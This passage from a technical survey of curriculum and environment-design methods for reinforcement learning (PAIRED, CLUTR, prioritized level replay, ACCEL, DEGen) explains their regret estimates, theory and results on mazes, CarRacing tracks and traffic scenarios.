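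A learned value network can be too optimistic, so Mead and colleagues make the comparison over many shorter stretches of the drive. For a stretch of n steps that begins at step t, let Eₖ be the rewards over the first k steps plus the predicted value at the end of them, with the usual discounting. Then

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(E₀, E₁, …, Eₙ) − Eₙ

which is how far the prospects at the end of the stretch have fallen below the best prospects along the way. They blend the different lengths with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, average over the drive, and set the score to zero if the policy has never solved the level.

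Suppose the value network predicts −20 as a car enters the ramp and 50 as it draws level with a gap. The driver hesitates, the prediction drops to −60, and the drive ends in a crash at −100. Without discounting, and looking ahead to the end each time, the three shortfalls are 150, 150 and 40. The drive's score is their average, about 113, as long as the policy has solved the merge another time. Positive value loss at λ = 1 is zero for the same drive, because each prediction was higher than the outcome.

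On the unwinnable merge with one mild crash, MNA is 5.625, the same as positive value loss, until the final rule sets it to zero. The rule removes the reward for luck but makes the other weakness explicit. A winnable merge also scores zero until the policy first solves it, because Mead and colleagues call any level the policy has never solved "approximately unsolvable".

The paper compares the scores on simple mazes, on mazes where the policy must fetch a key to unlock a door, and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. The table gives the share of successful attempts on human-designed test levels, averaged over eight training runs per method. DEGen is the paper's own level generator.

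| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Prioritized level replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Prioritized level replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
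| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

The key mazes show how much a poor score can hurt training. The locked door blocks the way in only a few random mazes, so a method has to identify those few as valuable. Prioritized level replay with positive value loss or MaxMC did worse than training on random levels, while using MNA raised its result to 84%. PAIRED also did very badly. Mead and colleagues explain that its antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so neither learns to use the key, and the estimated regret stays low for mazes that require it.

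Sokoban is closer to the problem of unwinnable traffic, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle impossible and most random puzzles are impossible. Domain randomization learned nothing useful there, whereas ACCEL with MaxMC solved half of the test attempts. So a regret estimate can be valuable even when winnable levels are rare. But Sokoban gives no reward for failed attempts, so an impossible puzzle can never produce a lucky result. If a driving reward deducts more for harder crashes, an unwinnable scenario can produce one. SFL's 2% solve rate suggests that its success in robot navigation does not carry over to every task.

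### Rewarding the generator for each part of a level

A better regret estimate does not help much if training cannot identify which of the level generator's choices earned the reward. A learned generator normally builds the whole level first and receives one score after the policy has finished. If it made sixty choices, training has to identify the ones that mattered by trial and error, and some may concern places that the policy never visited.

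Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) builds a level while the policy moves through it, filling in unbuilt squares when they come into view and before the policy takes its next step. Mead and colleagues reward each of the generator's choices with the part of the regret estimate that the policy produces between that choice and the next. On a road, this would be like laying out the next bend as the car approaches and scoring it by how the car handles it.

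DEGen's advantage over prioritized level replay grew with the size of the maze. On 17 by 17 key mazes, with both methods using MNA, DEGen solved 78% of test attempts and prioritized level replay solved 77%. When the training mazes measured 21 by 21, DEGen solved 80% and prioritized level replay 43%. With positive value loss or MaxMC as the regret estimate instead of MNA, DEGen did no better than domain randomization, and usually did worse.

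A DEGen training run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for prioritized level replay. The comparisons above matched the methods on policy updates, not computing time. DEGen also requires identifying which parts of a level the policy is about to see. That is simple in a grid, but Mead and colleagues expect it to be harder in robotics. In traffic, a generator could add a parked van as it comes into view, but another driver's intention to brake never comes into view, so there is no equivalent moment to add it.

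### Other ways to correct the estimates

*TRACED* (2025) keeps positive value loss and adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in the level:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α × transition-prediction error

A theorem in the paper bounds the gap between true regret and positive value loss by a constant plus a multiple of the prediction error. If α equals that multiple, only the constant remains in the bound. This improves the worst case but does not guarantee a better estimate on any particular level. The added term could also make the problem of luck worse. No model can predict when the car behind will brake, so the unwinnable merge would keep some prediction error and score higher because of it.

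*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) covers how to measure a level's novelty. Novelty may add variety to training, but on its own it doesn't show whether anyone can survive the level.

Another option is to extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that, when every return is 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is the variance of the returns. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that the variance could therefore serve as the score in other tasks. In driving, this score would again reward luck. The four returns from the unwinnable merge have a variance of about 169, which is higher than the variance for a winnable merge that returns 80 or −100 and that the policy completes once in 200 attempts. If the designer counts only completed merges, the unwinnable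 one scores zero again.

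## Generating race tracks with a learned adversary (PAIRED)

Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED performed badly on race tracks, even though racing looks like an easy test for a regret-based method because an empty track gives a designer few ways to make success impossible. The level generator came to favour simple tracks, and the protagonist eventually could not drive even those. Later work explained much of this failure, and one repaired version of PAIRED outperformed the strongest replay method on copies of Formula One circuits.

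### The CarRacing simulator

CarRacing is a small driving game from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning. The car has to complete a lap of a closed track. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the game's track generator so that a designer could control it.

A designer specifies a track by placing up to 12 control points on a 10-by-10 grid, which the simulator scales up to the size of the playing field. The simulator then turns the points into a closed Bézier curve, a smooth curve that bends towards its control points. Each cell can hold only one point, which keeps the track from overlapping itself too much, and the track's curvature must stay within fixed limits. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 of the 100 cells, before the curvature limits rule any out.

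The policy receives an image of 96 by 96 pixels. The top 84 rows show the car and the nearby track from above, and the bottom 12 rows are a dashboard with the latest action and the return so far. For each decision, the policy outputs steering between −1 and 1, gas between 0 and 1, and brake between 0 and 1. The simulator repeats each decision for 8 time steps. A training track has a limit of 1,000 time steps, so the policy makes at most 125 decisions.

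The track consists of L tiles. The policy earns 1000/L points for each tile it reaches for the first time and loses 0.1 points per time step. A full lap in 600 steps therefore earns 1000 − 60 = 940 points. Straying too far from the track ends the drive without a further penalty, so a car that does this after half a lap and 300 steps keeps 500 − 30 = 470 points.

With this reward, returns spread over a continuous range, so the theorem of Dennis and colleagues, which assumes separate bands of returns for success and failure, does not apply. A careful driver can also probably complete nearly every track. CarRacing can therefore test whether PAIRED's estimate of regret leads to useful levels, but not whether PAIRED avoids unwinnable ones.

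### One round of PAIRED

The generator, also called the adversary or the teacher in the papers, is a neural network that places one control point at a time. It takes as input the grid with the points placed so far, the current step number, and 16 random numbers that let it produce different tracks. It outputs a probability for each free cell. Jiang and colleagues also tried a generator that chose continuous coordinates, but it learned more slowly and tended to stay close to random placement.

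One round of training has four steps:

1. The generator places its points, and the simulator builds the track.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each drive the track, separately.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's, which gives the regret estimate described in the previous section.
4. PPO updates all three networks. The generator's reward is the gap, and each driver's reward is its own return.

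In the last step, the original algorithm of Dennis and colleagues instead gives the antagonist the gap as its reward and the protagonist the negative of the gap. On average, this pushes both drivers in the same direction as their own returns would. They drive separately, so the protagonist can't lower the antagonist's return and can only shrink the gap by driving better. Using each driver's own return has a practical advantage, because points arrive tile by tile and the driver can learn which bend it drove badly.

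Sixteen copies of the simulator run in parallel. Each update uses 125 decisions from each copy, or 2,000 in total, so a full training run of 5 million decisions allows 2,500 updates. With one track per copy per update, the generator receives roughly 40,000 scores over the run. A run took Jiang and colleagues about 24 hours, compared with 18 hours for training on random tracks.

### How the tracks should become harder

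Dennis and colleagues expected this loop to produce a curriculum that starts with easy levels and gets harder as the protagonist improves. If the reward includes a bonus for efficiency, the antagonist earns more on easier levels. The generator then gets its highest reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. In CarRacing, the penalty of 0.1 points per time step acts as such a bonus.

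Suppose the antagonist scores 900 points on a plain oval and 600 on a twisting track, while the protagonist scores 400 and 300. The gap is 500 on the oval and 300 on the twisting track, so the generator learns to build ovals. Once the protagonist has practised enough to score 850 on the oval, the gap there falls to 50. The twisting track now gives the generator the higher reward, so it starts building twisting tracks instead.

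All of this depends on the protagonist learning to drive the oval. If it doesn't, the generator has no reason to build anything else.

### Why the tracks became simpler instead

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) plotted the returns of PAIRED's two drivers, the protagonist and the antagonist, on the generated tracks. The protagonist stayed behind the antagonist throughout training and eventually stopped improving, while the antagonist kept doing well. After about 2 million steps, the complexity of the tracks fell steeply. By the end of training, at 5 million steps, the generator was producing simple round tracks that the antagonist could drive easily but the protagonist still could not drive.

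The training curves from Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. During training, they also tested the protagonist on the original CarRacing tracks, which are simpler than the Bézier ones, and by the end it could no longer drive those successfully either. Its average return on the Formula One copies was 26 points, while a car that completes a lap gets well over 700 even if it uses all the time the test allows.

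Minimax adversaries tend to make levels impossible, whereas PAIRED made tracks that were too simple. These tracks were winnable, and the protagonist was weak enough that true regret on them was large. But true regret was probably large on the harder tracks too, and PAIRED's estimate missed this. Suppose the best possible driver could earn 920 points on both the oval and the twisting track. True regret is then 520 on the oval and 620 on the twisting track, so a designer with perfect knowledge would choose the twisting one. PAIRED's estimate is higher for the oval because the antagonist also drives poorly on the twisting track. If the generator then stops building twisting tracks, the antagonist gets no more practice on them, and the error is likely to persist.

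The curves also show that the system was not at a Nash equilibrium, which is the theory's main assumption. Dennis and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Here it did worse throughout training, so the guarantee of a minimax-regret policy does not apply.

It is less clear why the protagonist failed to learn a round track that the antagonist mastered. Azad, Gur and colleagues (2022) point out in *CLUTR* that the two drivers have the same network design, settings and training tracks, and differ only in their random starting weights. Mediratta and colleagues describe this as an exploration problem, in which the early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. They take this as a sign of how much the order of the first few levels can matter.

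Azad and colleagues argue that the drivers' similarity is also a reason to distrust a large gap. Two nearly identical learners should be about equally good, so a track where one does much better may simply suit that learner's habits. Practice on such a track might not help with other tracks.

### Why the generator is hard to train

The generator gets a single score for all 12 control points, and a run of about 40,000 tracks gives PPO few comparisons from which to work out which points mattered. Mead and colleagues tried to solve this problem with DEGen. The problem is worse in mazes, where Mediratta and colleagues count more than 169 parameters to set before the first reward.

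The best tracks for the generator to produce also change as both drivers learn. A track that produces a gap of 300 early in training may produce a gap of 50 a few hundred updates later. The generator's input contains nothing about how the drivers currently drive, so it can adapt only through small updates based on its rewards. Jiang and colleagues consider this slow adaptation inherent in PAIRED and contrast it with prioritized level replay, which can switch to a different stored level at once.

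A further problem is that the generator can settle on a few designs too early. Entropy measures how widely it spreads its choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing cell i. For the first control point, H is ln 100, or about 4.6, if all 100 cells are equally likely. It is 0.69 if the generator always picks one of two cells with equal probability, and zero if it always picks the same one. Mediratta and colleagues observed the generator's entropy collapsing before the end of training in mazes, where it went on to build nearly empty grids. A generator in this state rarely tries anything new, so it is unlikely to find out that another kind of level would now bring a higher reward.

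### Repairing PAIRED

Jiang and colleagues responded to the collapse with REPAIRED, which stores the generated tracks and replays the best of them. Mediratta and colleagues instead tested three changes to how PAIRED itself learns.

The simplest is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of H to the training objective to reward spreading choices widely. Jiang and colleagues had tried multipliers of 0 and 0.01 for the generator, and their PAIRED results use no bonus. Mediratta and colleagues searched up to 0.2 and chose 0.1 for the generator on race tracks and 0.05 for the two drivers. This change alone raised the average return on the Formula One copies from 26 to 498.

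With a large enough entropy bonus, the generator would place its points at random, which is domain randomization. That does not seem to have happened here, because policies trained on random tracks average only about 342 on the same circuits. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the generator's bonus from that of the drivers' bonus. Jiang and colleagues had found that an entropy bonus tended to hurt a driver training on random tracks, so the generator's bonus is the more likely cause of the improvement.

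The second change, behavioural cloning, makes one driver imitate the other. In the one-way version, the protagonist minimises

PPO loss + c × average of D(antagonist's action probabilities ‖ protagonist's action probabilities)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant c sets the strength of the imitation and was 0.5 for race tracks. The average is over situations from the protagonist's own drives, and the extra term is applied only periodically, once every 10 gradient updates in CarRacing. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist the same way.

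Having the protagonist copy the antagonist makes sense in PAIRED because the generator earns a high reward only on tracks that the antagonist drives much better than the protagonist. The antagonist can therefore demonstrate competent driving where the protagonist is stuck. For example, the protagonist may enter a round track too fast and slide off at the same place every time. Its attempts hardly differ, so PPO has little to compare. By copying the antagonist's action probabilities, the protagonist can learn to brake there, even if it has never tried braking. As the protagonist catches up, the performance gap closes, and the generator has to look for another kind of track.

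The table gives each method's average return on the 20 copies of Formula One tracks, over ten training runs. Robust PLR, the replay method in the last row, does not use a learned generator.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 |
| PAIRED, one-way copying | 129 |
| PAIRED, two-way copying | 220 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and one-way copying | 386 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus | 498 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and two-way copying | 641 |
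| Robust PLR | 531 |

Copying on its own helps only a little. With the entropy bonus, one-way copying lowers the score from 498 to 386, while two-way copying raises it to 641. Mediratta and colleagues do not explain this difference in detail. One possibility is that two-way copying stops the antagonist from developing its own habits, so the generator can no longer get a high reward for tracks that merely suit those habits. Consistent with this, the tracks generated with both changes had sharper turns and began to resemble real circuits.

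The best version of PAIRED beat robust PLR on 19 of the 20 circuits, all but the Mexican one. The researchers chose its settings by its returns on the German, Italian and Singaporean circuits, which are also part of the test. Jiang and colleagues had done the same for robust PLR. Leaving out these three circuits hardly changes the result, since PAIRED averages 639 on the other 17 and robust PLR averages 525. But the two methods did not use equal resources, because PAIRED also trains a second driver and a generator.

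The best combination of repairs depends on the task. On mazes with a fixed budget of 25 blocks, the entropy bonus with one-way copying did best, solving 59% of test attempts. Two-way copying with the bonus solved 39%, less than the 45% for the bonus alone. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents were already about equally good in these sparse mazes, so the antagonist did not need to copy the protagonist. On mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus alone did best. Anyone using PAIRED for traffic would therefore have to test which repair suits the task.

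Two-way copying also weakens the link to the theory. The equilibrium result requires the generator and the antagonist to respond optimally to the protagonist. An antagonist penalized for driving differently from the protagonist may give up some return to avoid the penalty, and the measured gap then understates regret even further.

### Replacing the generator with random edits

The third change by Mediratta and colleagues replaces the learned generator with an evolutionary editor but keeps PAIRED's comparison of two drivers. The editor borrows from ACCEL, the replay method that makes small random changes to stored levels. Both drivers try a random level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if the gap in their performance is large enough. Later, the drivers train on stored levels, and the algorithm edits those levels at random and scores the results in the same way.

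The researchers tested the editor only on mazes and on BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, so it has no Formula One score. In the experiment on mazes with up to 60 blocks, agents trained with the editor solved 50% of test attempts, compared with 21% for the original PAIRED, 52% for PAIRED with an entropy bonus, and 61% for ACCEL. On BipedalWalker, the editor also beat the original PAIRED but not ACCEL.

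ACCEL finds its levels in much the same way, so the comparison mainly tests how levels are scored. ACCEL scores them by the positive value loss of a single policy. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that this score picked better training levels than the gap between two drivers did. If that also holds for driving, PAIRED has a weakness that a better generator would not remove. But copying may again reduce it, since in a separate experiment the editor with one-way copying solved 79% of maze attempts, against 75% for ACCEL. Adding the entropy bonus to that combination lowered the figure to 61%.

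### Choosing tracks from a learned space

PAIRED's generator has to learn what tracks look like and, at the same time, which ones to choose. CLUTR, a method by Azad and colleagues, separates the two tasks by training a variational autoencoder on a million random tracks before any driving begins. One of the autoencoder's two networks compresses a track's control points into 64 numbers, and the other reconstructs the points from those numbers. Similar tracks should end up with similar numbers.

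The second network stays fixed from then on. The generator outputs 64 coordinates in a single step, the fixed network converts them into control points, and the rest of the loop runs as in PAIRED. Because the generator now makes only one decision before receiving its reward, credit no longer has to be assigned across 12 placements.

The map also removes duplicate descriptions of the same track. The same 12 points can be listed in about 479 million orders, and a generator that places them one by one may have to learn about many of these separately. Azad and colleagues sort each track's points before passing them to the autoencoder, so each track has only one description.

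With the standard regret estimate and 5 million steps of training, CLUTR averaged 276 on the Formula One copies, compared with 26 for PAIRED. Both methods scored higher with a variant called flexible regret after only 2 million steps, with CLUTR reaching 468 and PAIRED 257.

Flexible regret drops the fixed roles of protagonist and antagonist. It is the average return of the better driver minus the mean of both drivers' averages. If these averages are a and b, this comes to

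max(a, b) − (a + b)/2 = |a − b| / 2

The generator therefore gets the same reward whichever driver is ahead. With returns of 900 and 400, it gets 250 either way. This removes its incentive to favour one driver, although it can still gain reward from tracks on which the two drivers' returns differ. On the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, versions without a fixed antagonist did worse than the original, so the benefit may be specific to tasks like racing, where the protagonist tends to fall behind.

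Part of the gain may also come from which policy the researchers tested. With flexible regret, they tested whichever driver had the higher average return over the last ten training steps, but with standard regret they always tested the protagonist, which in PAIRED was much weaker than the other driver. Azad and colleagues add that flexible regret changes the game between the generator and the drivers, so the robustness guarantee no longer holds.

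Two experiments with the standard estimate help explain CLUTR's improvement. Letting the second network keep learning from the regret reward lowered the return by 29%, which supports the researchers' view that a changing map makes the generator's task harder. Training the autoencoder on unsorted points lowered the return by 31%, even with ten times as much data and five times as much training. Both weakened versions still scored more than seven times as high as PAIRED, so neither the fixed map nor the sorting alone can account for most of the gain. Choosing the whole track in one step, which both versions kept, may matter more.

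The gap between the two drivers also settled lower in CLUTR than in PAIRED, although both generators were trained to maximise it. Azad and colleagues interpret a small gap between near-identical drivers as a sign that the tracks are just beyond what the protagonist can do. If they are right, a generator that finds very large gaps may train the protagonist less well than one that does not.

Even CLUTR's best result was below the 531 scored by robust PLR, which draws tracks at random and chooses which to replay. Azad and colleagues leave open the question of when a learned generator is worth using. Unlike CLUTR, DEGen keeps the separate decisions and rewards each one. This does not work directly for a closed Bézier track, because moving one control point can change the road well beyond the nearest bend. A version for racing would probably have to build the track piece by piece and still close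 the loop.

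## Selecting and replaying random tracks (prioritized level replay)

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws its new tracks at random, so it has no generator to train. Each track needs an identifier that lets the simulator rebuild it, such as its list of control points. If the track's parameters leave some details to chance, the identifier must also include the random seed.

### One round of PLR

Each episode has four steps:

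1. The algorithm decides at random whether to replay. With probability p, the replay rate, it picks a stored track. Otherwise it draws a new one.
2. The policy drives the track. In the original version, PPO then updates the policy on that drive.
3. The algorithm scores the drive, using positive value loss in CarRacing, and records the score and the episode number.
4. A new track enters the buffer if there is room. If the buffer is full, the algorithm finds the stored track with the lowest replay probability and replaces it if the new track scored higher.

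In CarRacing, Jiang and colleagues used a replay rate of 0.5 and a buffer of 8,000 tracks. A run of roughly 40,000 drives therefore draws about 20,000 new tracks, and the first 8,000 enter the buffer regardless of their scores.

### How likely each track is to return

The probability of replaying stored track i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The first term depends on Sᵢ, the track's latest score. The function h can be the score itself (proportional prioritization) or 1 divided by the track's rank (rank prioritization). A temperature β of 1 leaves differences in h unchanged, and lower values exaggerate them. The second term depends on staleness, which is the current episode number c minus Cᵢ, the episode in which the policy last drove the track. The staleness weight ρ sets the balance between the two terms.

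For CarRacing, Jiang and colleagues used proportional prioritization with β = 1 and ρ = 0.7. Suppose the buffer holds only three tracks:

| Track | Score | Episodes since last drive | Score term | Staleness term | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.31 |

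Staleness outweighs score here, so the track with the highest score is the least likely to be replayed. The settings that Jiang and colleagues chose for mazes (rank prioritization, β = 0.3, ρ = 0.3) would give the same tracks probabilities of 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. Selection in CarRacing therefore favors high-scoring tracks fairly mildly. In a full buffer, a track with average staleness and ten times the average score is replayed only 3.7 times as often as the average track.

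Staleness matters because a track's score describes the policy as it was when it last drove that track. The policy may have mastered the track since then, or it may now be able to learn from a track that scored zero because every attempt failed. Without the staleness term, a track that scored zero would never be replayed. *Prioritized Level Replay* tested the method on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. The average return on unseen levels was 28% higher than with uniform sampling, and the gains appeared only when the replay probability used both the score and staleness terms.

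The staleness term also makes the method replay levels that are impossible to complete. With ρ = 0.7, a level with a score of zero and average staleness is still replayed at 70% of the average rate. Right after that replay, its staleness is also zero, so it is the first to be replaced when a new level has a positive score. An impossible level can stay longer if a lucky result raises its score.

PLR can produce a curriculum without any information about difficulty. In two families of mazes with several difficulty grades, *Prioritized Level Replay* found that the method gradually shifted towards harder mazes. For one family, the paper plots a run in which the shift began only after about 4,000 updates. In the same family, a policy trained on 6,000 mazes did better on unseen ones than a policy trained on uniform draws from all 4 billion or so.

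### Training on fewer drives

Robust PLR changes only the second step. The policy still drives new random tracks so that the algorithm can score them, but PPO does not update the policy on these drives. At a replay rate of 0.5, half of all drives are therefore not used for training.

This change, which Jiang and colleagues call counterintuitive, improved test results. After 250 million steps of training on mazes, robust PLR policies succeeded in about 60% of attempts on eight kinds of test maze, compared with 50% for the original PLR and 40% for domain randomization. Robust PLR reached 70% when trained for twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as the original. It also beat the original on the Formula One copies.

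One explanation is that random levels can pull the policy away from the levels where its regret is highest. The table adds numbers to an example from a proof by Jiang and colleagues. Tracks A and B look identical until it is too late to change line, so no policy can drive both well. There are so many other tracks that a random draw almost never produces A or B.

| Policy | Track A | Track B | Any other track |
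|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All-rounder, better on A | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| All-rounder, better on B | 0 | 52 | 26 |

A policy that picks either of the two specialists with equal probability averages 50 on each of A and B. Its worst-case regret is 50, the lowest possible.

Suppose the original PLR replays tracks A and B equally often, and replays make up half of the training. A specialist averages 50 on the replays and 0 on the random tracks, or 25 overall. An all-rounder averages 26 on both the replays and the random tracks, so training favours the all-rounders. A policy that picks between the all-rounders by coin toss scores 26 on track A, where the best driver scores 100, so its regret there is 74. Robust PLR trains only on A and B, where a specialist averages 50 and an all-rounder 26, so it favours the specialists.

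The example also shows that robustness can come at the expense of performance on ordinary tracks. The specialists get no reward there, so a developer who expects mostly ordinary tracks may prefer the all-rounders. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* offers some practical support for this preference, reporting that methods of this kind tend to work best when the policy also trains on some unfiltered random levels.

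### The dual curriculum game

Jiang and colleagues generalize the argument with a game between one policy and two designers. The first designer sets the level with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. If they choose levels θ₁ and θ₂, the policy π tries to maximise

p × V^θ₁(π) + (1 − p) × V^θ₂(π)

PLR has two designers, each maximising its own objective. The first replays levels to maximise regret. The second draws random levels, and its objective is constant, so every choice is equally good. Domain randomization has only the random designer, and PAIRED has only a generator that maximises regret.

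The theorem relates this game to the simpler one with a single designer. Let D be the largest possible difference between the two designers' objectives. At a Nash equilibrium of the dual game, the policy and the combined mix of levels are also close to an equilibrium of the single-designer game. "Close" means that neither side could gain more than ε by changing only its own choice, where ε depends on the designer:

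- For the first designer alone, ε = 2D(1 − p).
- For the second designer alone, ε = 2Dp.
- For one designer that maximises the weighted sum of both objectives, ε = 2Dp(1 − p).

For PLR, the first case matters most. The policy is the best response to the mix of replayed and random levels. Replacing the random share with replayed levels can change any policy's average return by at most (1 − p) times the return range, which is the highest possible return minus the lowest. The replacement can lower the learned policy's return by that amount and raise the best alternative policy's return by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

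The first corollary applies this to the original PLR. If W is the return range, then at equilibrium

worst-case regret ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + 2W(1 − p)

The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but the wording and proof make this meaning clear. The last term is a tenth of the return range at p = 0.95 and the whole range at p = 0.5, the replay rate in CarRacing. Regret can never exceed the return range, so the corollary adds no guarantee for the original PLR in CarRacing.

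A weak bound does not prove that a method performs badly, but in the example with the specialists and all-rounders, the original PLR ends up with 24 points more regret than necessary, nearly a quarter of the return range.

Dropping the updates on random levels removes the problem in theory. Robust PLR still makes half of its drives on new tracks, but it trains only on replayed levels, so p, the share of training in the bound that uses replayed levels, is 1. The extra term then disappears, and at equilibrium the policy is a minimax-regret policy.

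### Where the guarantee stops

Like PAIRED's guarantee, these results hold only at a Nash equilibrium, which training may never reach. They also assume the designer uses true regret, but the replay designer in CarRacing uses an estimate and gives staleness more than twice the weight of the score.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes a method with a convergence proof. The designer assigns a probability to each level in a fixed, finite set and raises the probabilities of high-regret levels in small steps. An entropy bonus keeps the designer from choosing only one level. The policy learns with a much smaller step size than the designer. Under the paper's assumptions, training gets close to a point where neither the designer nor the policy can improve much through small changes. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because a very different policy might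 still do better. The practical version drops some of the assumptions because they hurt performance.

Even at equilibrium, PLR can select only from scenes that random sampling generates. In the merging example from the first section, one random scene in ten thousand was demanding in every respect. Among 20,000 new scenes, PLR would find two of these on average. It could replay both many times, but two scenes are few to learn a general skill from.

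The random generator must also be able to produce the kinds of situations the car will meet later. Jiang considers this especially hard for driving, because a realistic simulator needs other drivers who are already competent, and competent drivers are what the training is meant to produce. He suggests combining PLR with self-play.

### Replaying tracks from a learned generator

REPAIRED replaces PLR's random draws with PAIRED's generator. The protagonist and the antagonist each have their own buffer. When the generator builds a new track, both agents drive it without learning, and the generator trains as in PAIRED. The track can then enter either buffer. In replay episodes, each agent trains on a track from its own buffer.

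In this design, both designers aim to maximize regret, so their objectives are identical and D is zero. By a second corollary, the protagonist's policy at equilibrium is a minimax-regret policy for any mix of new and replayed tracks.

The buffers can also counteract PAIRED's drift towards simple tracks by keeping earlier, more complex ones available. However, the generator learns more slowly because it trains only on new tracks.

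In the maze tests, REPAIRED succeeded in about 40% of attempts, compared with 20% for PAIRED. REPAIRED did no better than domain randomization there, and on the Formula One copies it did slightly worse than training on random tracks. Replay offset much of the harm from PAIRED's generator, but these results show no advantage to using that generator instead of drawing levels at random.

### Editing the best levels

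ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) searches for new levels near those that already scored well. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. It works like robust PLR, except that after the policy trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy of that level. The policy then drives the copy without learning from it. If the copy's score is high enough, it enters the buffer, and ACCEL may later edit it again.

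In mazes, an edit adds or removes a block or moves the goal, and ACCEL makes five edits at a time. In BipedalWalker, an edit slightly raises or lowers one of eight terrain settings. ACCEL usually starts with empty mazes or nearly flat ground and lets the changes accumulate. In one series of successively edited mazes, policies from four stages of training could all solve generation 27, but only the two latest did well on generation 63.

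The table compares results on 12 kinds of test maze and six walking courses. A return of about 300 on a walking course is close to perfect.

| Method | Mazes solved | Average return in BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90% | 203 |

Starting with simple levels made little difference in mazes but a large one in BipedalWalker, where many random courses are too hard to be useful. In a separate, shorter maze experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edits with an equal number of new random mazes, and the success rate fell from 79% to 58%. This suggests that the edits account for much of the gain. An editor trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the score reached 74%, compared with 79% for random edits.

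ACCEL assumes that small edits change regret only slightly, so levels close to a high-regret level should also have high regret. This assumption fails at the boundary between winnable and unwinnable levels. The car on the ramp needs 39 metres to stop. Suppose each edit shortens the ramp by 5 metres, every crash carries the same penalty, and the policy has not learned to brake. Regret is large at 45 and 40 metres, then drops to zero at 35. Edits that keep making a level harder will eventually cross this boundary. ACCEL then relies on the score to reject the unwinnable level, but a lucky outcome can prevent the rejection.

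The size of the edit matters too. *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, which applies ACCEL to levels and tasks together, found that making only one edit at a time cut performance by about 40%, and making three cut it by about 15%. Sequences of 20 edits made almost no difference. Larger changes explore more, but they are also more likely to break something.

### What an edit must preserve in traffic

Moving a block in a maze nearly always produces another valid maze, even if it can't be solved, but an edit can more easily make a traffic scene invalid. If an edit moves a parked van into the path of a recorded car, the car will drive through the van unless the simulator recalculates the car's movements. If it does, the cars behind may also have to brake.

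*Lamarck's Driving School*, which evolves training scenarios through crossover and mutation, checks that the resulting scenarios obey physical limits, leave the driving task feasible, and stay within the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the developers designed the car. Abouelazm and colleagues, who adapted ACCEL to traffic, prevent some errors by placing vehicles only at valid points on the road and choosing destinations that the car can reach. This keeps scenes coherent, but cars in valid positions can still box in the learning car.

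A stricter approach is to leave a known path through the scene unaffected. *Decictor* (2024), a tool for testing the decisions of self-driving systems, changes only the other road users and keeps its changes inside "safe zones", where they are unlikely to affect the car's original best path. According to the paper, it may be impossible to guarantee that the path stays unaffected, partly because road users influence each other's movements.

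If the path stays clear, the edited scene is still winnable but requires no new manoeuvre, so edits of this kind cannot turn an easy merge into a tight one. They may still help training. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that an edit that leaves the best solution unchanged works like data augmentation, because the policy has to find the same solution when the scene looks different.

An editor designed to create harder merges could test each one by replaying a safe drive recorded in the original scene. If the same steering and braking get the car safely through the edited scene, the scene is winnable, but a crash would not prove that it is unwinnable.

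## Transfer from generated tracks to Formula One circuits

Jiang and colleagues recreated 20 Formula One circuits to test whether a policy trained on generated tracks also drives well on human-designed circuits. Robust PLR did best in their experiments. Other researchers have since reported higher scores and added a minimax adversary.

### Twenty circuits, no further training

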